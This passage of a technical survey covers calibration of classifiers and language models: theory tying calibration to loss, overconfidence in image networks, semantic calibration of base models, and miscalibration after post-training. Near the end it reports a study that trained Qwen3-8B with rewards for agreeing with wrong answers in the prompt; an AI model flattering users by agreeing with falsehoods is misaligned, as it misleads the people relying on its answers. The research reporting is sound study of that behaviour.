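$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

For the left side, let $\beta = \mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))\,\eta(f(X))]$ for any allowed $\eta$. Adding $\beta\eta$ to the outputs changes the squared error by $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, a reduction of at least $\beta^2$. Clipping the adjusted outputs to $[0, 1]$ never increases the error. The right side holds because adding $\eta$ changes the squared error by $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))\,\eta(f(X))] + \mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, so the reduction is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

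A similar result holds for cross-entropy. Here the corrections apply to the score before it becomes a probability and can move it by up to 4. If no gradual correction of this kind would lower the loss by more than $\delta$ nats, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For $\delta = 0.0002$, this bound is 0.01.

Both versions concern the expected loss on the distribution the inputs come from. Training can fail to meet this condition because the model cannot express the correction, or because a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee a low loss on new ones.

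### When the model cannot express the correction

Logistic regression on two overlapping ranges, introduced in the last section, is an example of a model that cannot express the correction. It computes a single score $wx + b$ and passes it through an S-shaped curve. By symmetry, the best $b$ is zero, and minimizing the expected cross-entropy gives a slope $w$ of about 1.45. The fitted curve compares with the true chances as follows:

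| $x$ | Model's probability for label 1 | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

The model is overconfident inside the overlap and underconfident outside it. Its top probability averages 0.80, but its answers are right 75% of the time. More data would not help, because this curve is already the best one for the whole distribution.

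Correcting the outputs after training can still lower the loss. Replacing every output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.50, every higher one with 1 and every lower one with 0 produces the true probabilities and lowers the expected loss from 0.424 to 0.347 nats. Logistic regression cannot make this correction because its score must be a straight-line function of $x$. Błasiok and colleagues note that the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, describes logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it minimizes cross-entropy. This example shows that minimizing cross-entropy is not enough to ensure good calibration.

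Deep networks are less restricted because a few extra layers can compute a gradual correction. Błasiok and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized form of training that minimizes squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity. Suppose that adding a gradual correction always gives another model in the family and raises its complexity by at most one unit. Then the best model must have a post-processing gap of at most $\lambda$, because otherwise the corrected version would have a lower regularized loss. Its smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. They conjecture that ordinary training of neural networks behaves like this.

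### Overconfidence with the right model and limited data

A model can be overconfident even if it has exactly the right form. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression on data that a logistic model had generated. The inputs have $d$ normally distributed features, and the model is trained on $n$ examples with no penalty on large weights. As $d$ and $n$ grow with $d/n$ fixed at a small value, the model is overconfident at every predicted probability above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

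The cause is error in the estimated weights. Let $w_*$ be the true weight vector, $\hat{w}$ the estimate and $\theta$ the angle between them. Among inputs with a predicted probability of $p$, label 1 occurs with frequency

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\|w_*\|\,Z\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If the estimate points in a slightly wrong direction, $\cos\theta$ is below 1 and the true score is on average smaller than the predicted one. The true score also varies among these inputs, because some of it depends on features that the estimate weighs wrongly. Above one half the logistic curve flattens, so scores that fall below the average cost more probability than scores above it add. For example, if both vectors have length 1 and $\cos\theta = 0.9$, a prediction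 of 0.90 corresponds to a true frequency of about 0.87. An estimate that is too long makes the overconfidence worse.

In simulations with 100 features, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 0.25, and it grew with the ratio. They also fitted a multi-label version to 25,000 images from the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features per image. This model was overconfident on the real labels and more so on artificial labels generated by a fitted model, even though it had exactly the right form for those labels. They point out that a penalty on large weights would generally reduce the error, so the result does not cover regularized models.

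Underconfidence is possible in this theory but rare. To produce it, Bai and colleagues had to replace the logistic curve with an unusual one that steepens just above one half, and the model was underconfident only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Under their theory, a model in this setting cannot be underconfident at every confidence level. The broad underconfidence of some recent image classifiers must therefore have another cause.

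### Networks that fit their training set exactly

The effect is much larger when a network has enough capacity to get every training example right. For example, a two-label network might be right on all of its training examples and 90% of new ones. For simplicity, we can assume that it gives its chosen label the same probability every time.

| Probability given to each answer | Training loss | Loss on new examples |
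|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |

If a network classifies every training example correctly but only 90% of new examples, higher confidence still lowers its training loss, although 0.90 is the right probability for new examples. In the limit, the network gives every answer a probability of 1. It is then perfectly calibrated on its training set, but its calibration error on new examples equals its error rate of 10%.

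Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tracked this process in a small Vision Transformer (ViT) trained to tell cars from trucks in synthetic pictures modelled on CIFAR-10. The network trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 pictures. During the first 1,000 training steps, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test pictures, even though the test error was still above 20%. The training ECE then fell towards zero, while the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. A second network that received new pictures throughout training kept a low test ECE.

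Carrell and colleagues propose two empirical rules based on experiments with several architectures, though they say the rules have exceptions. The first is that networks trained on cross-entropy are nearly calibrated on their training data. The second is that the difference between training and test ECE is no larger than the difference between training and test error. Together, the rules imply that a network with similar error rates on training and test data should be well calibrated. The logistic regression with overlapping ranges breaks the first rule, since it is miscalibrated even on an unlimited training set.

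A network can overfit the loss without becoming less accurate. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with a hundred classes, and lowered the learning rate after 250 passes through the data. From then on, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so choosing the network by accuracy would have meant keeping the version with worse probabilities.

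This still happens with current training methods. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and found the lowest validation ECE at about pass 60. After that, accuracy improved only slightly, but the network gradually became almost as confident on pictures that had received low probabilities at pass 60 as on the easy ones. With plain cross-entropy, the final ECE was 3.4% on CIFAR-10, 9.2% on CIFAR-100 and 5.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. A ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 also reached its lowest ECE early.

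### How the evidence on image classifiers changed

Research in 2005 had found that small neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-label tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this was no longer true of modern networks:

| Network | Images | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-100 | 10.4% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100 | 15.0% |
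| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 6.3% |
| ResNet-152 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.4% |

LeNet-5, a small network of an older design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wide ResNet-32 had an average confidence of 87% on the same pictures but was right 72% of the time. The low expected calibration error (ECE) on SVHN is weak evidence of better calibration, because the error rate there was only 2% and the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on other datasets.

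Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks. ECE grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper or wider, even though accuracy improved. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, raised the ECE of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy. ECE kept falling as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the level that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim that these relationships are causal, but most of them fit the overfitting explanation. Larger networks can fit the training set more easily, and weight decay penalizes increases in confidence that come from larger weights.

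*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best were ViT and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets depend on. Within a family, larger models still tended to have somewhat higher ECE, but the differences were small. For example, one ViT had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017.

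There are two competing explanations for the improvement. Błasiok and colleagues attribute it to data, since older classifiers fitted small datasets exactly, whereas newer ones train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the test loss. Minderer and colleagues suspect architecture. They compared versions of one ResNet that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, and the ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, which is evidence against a simple effect of dataset size. However, the comparison does not settle the question. They measured these ECEs after temperature scaling, which removes most of the average overconfidence that the data explanation is meant to account for. Every version also had its final training on the same ImageNet pictures.

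*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks with extensive pretraining, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet, in contrast to the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older ViT. Its ECE was also higher than those of the ImageNet networks in the 2017 study.

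Label smoothing can make a classifier underconfident. It replaces each training label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all labels. If the uniform part has weight $\varepsilon$ and there are $K$ labels, the best output for label $k$ changes from the conditional probability $p_k$ to $(1-\varepsilon)p_k + \varepsilon/K$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a thousand labels, the best output for a label that is certain to be correct is about 0.90. The loss is still proper, but for the softened labels rather than the ones that occur. In tests by Minderer and colleagues, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident model family and the only one trained with label smoothing. Smoothing can also offset overconfidence from overfitting, so its effect on calibration depends on the amount of each. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the ECE of ResNet-50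 from 9.2% to 4.0% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 3.4% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10.

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, the scale and diversity of the pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible reasons their three models were underconfident, but they ran no experiments to separate them. Large-scale pretraining alone does not seem to be enough to cause underconfidence. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) kept large pretrained vision models such as DINOv2 and CLIP unchanged and trained a single new layer on top with plain cross-entropy. On ImageNet, the eight models they list had ECEs between 2.2% and 3.7%. Dividing the scores by 1.1, which lowers confidence, reduced the ECE of all eight, so these classifiers were slightly overconfident.

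For models that match pictures with text, confidence can depend almost entirely on a scaling factor. CLIP compares a picture with a description of each label and computes a similarity between −1 and 1. Suppose the right label has a similarity of 0.3 and 999 others have 0.1. Applying softmax directly to these similarities gives the right label a probability of about 0.1%, barely better than a random guess. CLIP normally multiplies the similarities by a large learned factor first, and Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses the raw similarities of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, and reports nearly uniform, underconfident probabilities.

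The same model can also be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested SmolVLM2-500M, a small model that answers questions about pictures. It was overconfident on one set of questions, with an ECE of 0.228. On another set it was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.431. It was right 92.2% of the time on that set but mostly gave its answers probabilities between 0.37 and 0.63. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an average confidence of 0.999 on the first set and was right 55.6% of the time.

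As of late 2026, neither the age nor the accuracy of an image classifier reliably predicts whether it is over- or underconfident. Networks trained with plain cross-entropy for many passes over a small dataset are still overconfident. Some heavily pretrained and regularized networks are underconfident on ImageNet, and others are close to calibrated. A user has to measure the direction of the error for each model and task.

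### What changed inputs do to calibration

Even that measurement holds only for inputs like those in the test. The earlier calibrated model gives 0.80 to two equally large groups with true chances of 0.99 and 0.61. If the harder group grows to three quarters of the inputs, the label occurs only 70.5% of the time and the model is overconfident by almost 10 points. The model and the true chances within each group have not changed, but part of the grouping loss, which was invisible in the reliability diagram, has become calibration error.

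Image classifiers usually become more overconfident when the pictures change. Minderer and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as blur and pixelation at five levels of severity. Most models were slightly overconfident on the original pictures and became more so as the distortions grew. Overconfidence grew more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer, and larger models generally stayed better calibrated than smaller ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a large increase in calibration error when a group of ImageNet models were tested on artistic renditions of the same objects, and a still larger increase for RxRx1, a collection of cell microscopy images.

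Underconfident models can become better calibrated on new or distorted pictures, even though their confidence falls less than their accuracy, as it does in overconfident models. For example, a model might have an average confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.86. If distortion lowers its confidence to 0.70 and its accuracy to 0.72, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy started above confidence. Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in the three newer networks, whose ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test pictures, while the ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-C, the newer networks' ECE fell as the distortions became more severe.

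Minderer and colleagues had already warned against reading such a fall in calibration error as robustness, because a bias towards low confidence suits a model to only one particular amount of change. After they used temperature scaling to remove the bias on ordinary pictures, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent's calibration error rose with the severity of the distortion, as it did for every other family. They also trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on the severity of the distortion, but afterwards the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level.

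The pattern did not carry over to medical images either. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (including BEiT) on ultrasound pictures, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The convolutional networks were better calibrated on all four datasets. When the researchers distorted the skin photographs, calibration error rose together with classification error for every network, including the two whose ECE had fallen on distorted ImageNet pictures. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from the training, particularly pretraining on many similar pictures, rather than from the architecture.

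## How well calibrated are language models?

Like most image classifiers, a language model is first trained with cross-entropy. It learns to predict the next token of a text, but someone who asks it a question usually wants to know whether the answer is true. Its calibration therefore depends on which event its probabilities are supposed to describe.

### The next token, the meaning and the truth

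Suppose a small model receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and can only answer "Paris", "Rome", "It's Paris" or "It's Rome". For simplicity, "It's" counts as one token.

| Answer so far | Next token | Raw probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Paris | 0.40 |
| (nothing) | It's | 0.50 |
| (nothing) | Rome | 0.10 |
| It's | Paris | 0.60 |
| It's | Rome | 0.40 |

The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 as the first token. If this number is right, 40% of the answers in text like the training data begin with that word. The probability of an answer that means Paris is higher, because the answer can also be worded "It's Paris". The total for both wordings is $0.40 + 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.70$. No single token in the table has this probability, and the most likely first token, "It's", does not name a city.

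The probability a model assigns to an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is true. Paris is the capital of France, so the probability that "Paris" is true is 1. But if 30% of the answers in the training data named Rome, a model that imitated them perfectly would give Rome a probability of 0.30. The difference matters most for popular misconceptions, which many people state as fact. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly distinguishes the distribution of text completions, the distribution of responses that a model should give, and the probabilities of events in the world.

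A model can also write "I am 70% sure" as part of its answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this number as a separate quantity because it is generated text. It need not equal the 0.40 or the 0.70.

If every next-token probability were exactly right in every context, multiplying and adding them would also give the right probability for each meaning. Calibration is a weaker property because it pools many contexts. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.80 at 1,000 positions in a collection of texts, and 100 of these tokens are answers to factual questions. If the model is right at 50 of those 100 positions and at 750 of the other 900, it is right at 800 of the 1,000, so these probabilities are calibrated. But it is right on only half of the factual questions, despite giving each of those answers a probability of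 0.80.

### Next tokens and multiple-choice letters

The three events are closest together in a multiple-choice test. The answer is a single letter, so it has only one wording, and an answer key determines which letter is right. A user can read the raw probabilities of A, B, C and D and compare them with the key.

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, usually do well on such tests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for next-token calibration as strong and notes that the probabilities of multiple-choice letters are often calibrated too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports results for six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 disciplines. Their ECE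 was small but not negligible, between 0.040 and 0.067 for five of the models and 0.103 for Gemma 3 27B.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between language models and overconfident image classifiers to training practice. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often train past that point.

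### Calibration of meanings

Most questions that people put to a language model have no lettered options. To test calibration on open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues group answers by meaning. For a question $x$, let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the answer $z$, and let $B_x(z)$ be the meaning of that answer. The probability of meaning $k$ is then

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\; B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x),$$

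which is the sum that gave 0.70 for Paris. There are far too many possible answers to add up in practice, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling:

1. They put the question to the model 50 times at temperature 1, which means that the model draws each token according to its raw probabilities.
2. They reduce each response to a short answer and group the answers that mean the same. For mathematics, a program extracts and compares the final results. For most other responses, a second language model does the extraction and the grouping.
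3. The share of the largest group is the semantic confidence. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer.

Semantic calibration is top-label calibration for these groups. Among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.70, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time. The estimate for a single question is somewhat noisy, because a share of 0.70 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 50 samples.

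The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. There were four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics in words), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models). Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to give a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Testing base and post-trained models in all three styles gives six configurations, and there were more than 650 experiments in all. The results were broadly as follows, with reasoning tested only on mathematics:

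| Model | Short answer | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Close to calibrated | Close to calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE. For Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2, it was 0.017 and 0.031 in the two configurations where the base model answered without reasoning, and ranged from 0.126 to 0.947 in the other four. An overconfident model can reach an error of 0.947 only if it gives nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong.

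Size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered without reasoning. Even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and the more accurate models did not have lower calibration errors. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had found that calibration improves with size.

Base models that reason step by step are underconfident because their most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a problem end in 72, while the other 20 contain slips and end in different numbers. The semantic confidence is 0.60. If the most common answer is nearly always right on such problems, its accuracy is close to 100% and the model is underconfident by almost 40 points, even though a single attempt would be right only about 60% of the time.

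These results concern only the most common meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect full calibration over all meanings, because a model would have to learn a separate correction for every possible list of probabilities.

The probabilities can also depend on how the question is worded. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, give the example of "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" A language model may produce quite different distributions of answers to two such questions, and at most one of the distributions can be correct, since the right answer is the same. Cox and colleagues sample responses to several paraphrases and combine them, and they report better calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. However, they measure how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong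 ones, and a model can score well on that measure even if all its probabilities are too high.

### Why predicting tokens could calibrate meanings

Base models are calibrated on meanings, which is surprising because their training never groups answers by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the link between calibration and loss in the last section. A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs, based on those outputs alone, would lower its expected loss. They prove a version of this for answers grouped by meaning. If a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.70 on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could lower its cross-entropy by giving less probability to every wording of its most probable answer.

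A language model can only make this correction one token at a time. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished answer will have the favourite meaning if the model writes a particular token next. The corrected probability of that token is

$$\tilde{p}(\text{token}) \;\propto\; p(\text{token})\,\big[\,1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g(\text{token})\,\big],$$

where $\tau$ sets the size of the correction. Lowering the probability of Paris from 0.70 to 0.60 in the example requires $e^{\tau} \approx 0.64$. The value of $g$ is 1 for "Paris", 0.60 for "It's" and 0 for "Rome", so the first-token probabilities change from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 to about 0.34, 0.52 and 0.13. If the model does write "It's", the probability of "Paris" as the next token falls from 0.60 to 0.49. The two wordings of Paris now add up to $0.34 + 0.52 \times 0.49 \approx 0.60$.

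To make this correction, the model needs a good estimate of $g$ for "It's" before it has named a city. This requires estimating how likely the model is to end up saying Paris, but not whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could compute the correction from the original probabilities and the values of $g$.

The rest of the explanation is a conjecture. Even if a small circuit can compute a correction, training may not find it. The argument also assumes that training on text leaves no easily learned improvement unused, but only weaker statements have been proved. It further assumes that no such improvement remains on each test dataset separately, although the model was trained on a much broader mixture of text.

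The explanation makes testable predictions. On an easy factual question, a model may well be able to predict its answer before it starts. On a mathematics problem that takes many steps, it usually cannot do so until it has done the reasoning, so the correction is hard to learn and calibration should suffer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, each in all three answer styles. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. Predictions were poor and calibration errors high when the models reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This support is encouraging but limited, because the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and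 one dataset.

### What post-training changes

After training a base model to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or earn reward. Some of this post-training still uses cross-entropy on example answers, while other methods reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Training on these rewards need not preserve calibration.

Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.70 and answer B with probability 0.30. The model gives A with probability $q$ and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

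$$0.70\,q + 0.30\,(1 - q) = 0.30 + 0.40\,q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Cross-entropy on the right answers would be lowest at $q = 0.70$. The reward is for giving the best answer as often as possible, so a model that always answers A has learned exactly what the training asked for, but its probability of 1 no longer matches how often A is right.

Many methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. The best probability for each answer is then proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its expected reward. If the starting model gave A the correct probability of 0.70, the best value of $q$ is 0.78 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 0.1$, so the penalty reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it.

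OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives an ECE of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model on part of MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration also worsened after post-training in all six of their model pairs. They tested each post-trained model with and without its chat template, the format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

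| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without template | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
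| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every post-trained model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so the format of the conversation explains only a small part of the problem. The increase in ECE varied greatly between developers, from 0.05 for the larger Llama to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma.

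These comparisons do not show which kind of training affects calibration, because post-training often combines several methods. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version trained further with cross-entropy on example conversations, and a third model made by training that version with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. This fits the argument that the change of objective harms calibration, although the evidence comes from only one lineage.

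Other studies report overconfidence too. *BaseCal* (2026) found it on TriviaQA for Olmo 2 models after different stages of post-training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence rises and overconfidence gets worse during reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. It also found ECEs above 0.3 on mathematics before this training began, mostly from overconfidence, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoning about mathematics were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that studies with different definitions of confidence are not directly comparable, which may apply here. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe overconfidence as the main fault of models trained on preferences. They chose their four test models partly for poor calibration, so their results cannot show how common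 overconfidence is.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

If the raw probabilities are unreliable, a user might instead ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. They asked whether a given answer was true and read the probability of the token "true", asked for the model's confidence as a percentage, and asked for it as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". In most of these tests, too, the post-trained models were worse calibrated than the base models.

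They then kept the question and answer the same but put the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, under all three methods. The average difference was 0.16 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for the percentage and 0.27 for the phrase. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

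The size of this effect varied widely between models. The percentage that Llama 3.1 70B gave changed by less than 2 points, while Qwen3 30B's changed by 35. The researchers tested every option of each question, so the answer shown under a model's name was not necessarily the one it had chosen. Since the chance that an answer is right cannot depend on who wrote it, at least one of the two confidence scores must be wrong whenever they differ.

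Post-training can also reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether this makes calibration worse. The study trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer in the prompt and a penalty of 1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE rose from 0.097 (95% CI 0.075 to 0.126) to 0.103 (95% CI 0.082 to 0.135). A difference at least this large would be fairly common by chance ($p = 0.38$).

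Despite the paper's title, the experiment therefore did not find a collapse. It does not rule one out either, because the training was short and the model resisted it. In two of three prompts sampled before training, the model corrected the wrong answer instead of agreeing with it. Sahoo calls the starting model, Qwen3-8B, a base model but also says instruction tuning explains its resistance, and Nakkiran and colleagues list the model as post-trained. If it was already post-trained, much of the usual damage to calibration may have happened before the experiment began.

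Few calibration figures are public for the most widely used models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The only earlier exception they named was the GPT-4 report. They point out that measuring calibration takes only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each answer, which most benchmarks already provide. They do not present their review as a complete survey, but the lack of reporting they found means that most of the evidence on calibration comes from open models that outside researchers can run themselves. Those results may not carry over to the leading closed models.

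### Small errors add up in long texts

The tests so far mostly involve short answers or a single choice. When a model writes a long text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model continues its own output, including any odd choices it has made. During training on human text, it always continued something a person had written.

Small errors per token can add up to large errors over a long text. If each token has a 1% chance of sending a text off course, 37% of texts are still on course after 100 tokens and 5% after 300. Divergence from the true distribution also accumulates. If it averages 0.0002 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the average error in the probability of a set of next tokens to 1 percentage point. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence totals 0.2 nats, and the limit for a statement about the whole text, such as "the story ends happily", is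 32 points.

Braverman and colleagues derive a similar limit for entropy. Suppose that a model has an average excess of $\varepsilon$ nats per token over texts of $T$ tokens, with a vocabulary of $M$ tokens. After a slight smoothing of the model to avoid extremely small probabilities, its cross-entropy on human text and the average entropy of its own text can differ by as much as

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

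The two quantities should be equal if the model's uncertainty is right. The bound on their difference grows with the square root of the sequence length $T$, so it is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ is about $1/T$ or larger. Braverman and colleagues show that no better general bound exists.

They also found a large difference in practice, measured in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss or entropy, and can be read as the number of equally likely choices for the next token. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but its own text reached 61.2 over long generations. For three other models, perplexity rose from 58.3 to 93.1, from 29.8 to 49.4 and from 28.1 to 34.7. The entropy of the generated text started near the right level and then drifted upwards, so the text became increasingly random.

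In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether larger models still have this problem. They used base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages (WikiText), stories (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests) for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the generated text rose.

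Cao and colleagues use a simple model to explain how this should change with size. It writes normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training, after which its output is highly random. In text, the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is roughly proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, so the chance of producing a token seen only once scales as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because there are always new rare tokens. The table compares the predicted exponents with those that Cao and colleagues fitted to the difference between entropy and loss as the models grew.

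| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.50 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the exponent is around −0.05 for the two text datasets and −0.3 for code. A model ten times larger therefore has an error only about 11% smaller on text, but about half as large on code. The newer families improve faster, and Cao and colleagues suspect changes in their training data are the reason. Three datasets are too few to confirm the simple model, but the results show that size alone had not removed the drift in these families.

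Chatbots nevertheless write long, coherent texts. One reason is that post-training, a temperature below 1, and rules that exclude unlikely tokens all lower the entropy. But Cao and colleagues found that post-training and lower temperatures also raised the loss on human text, because they took probability away from words that people use. In the largest post-trained models, the entropy was too low. Cao and colleagues prove that one could, in principle, correct the entropy without raising the loss by predicting how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each possible token. Their procedure requires too much computation to be practical.

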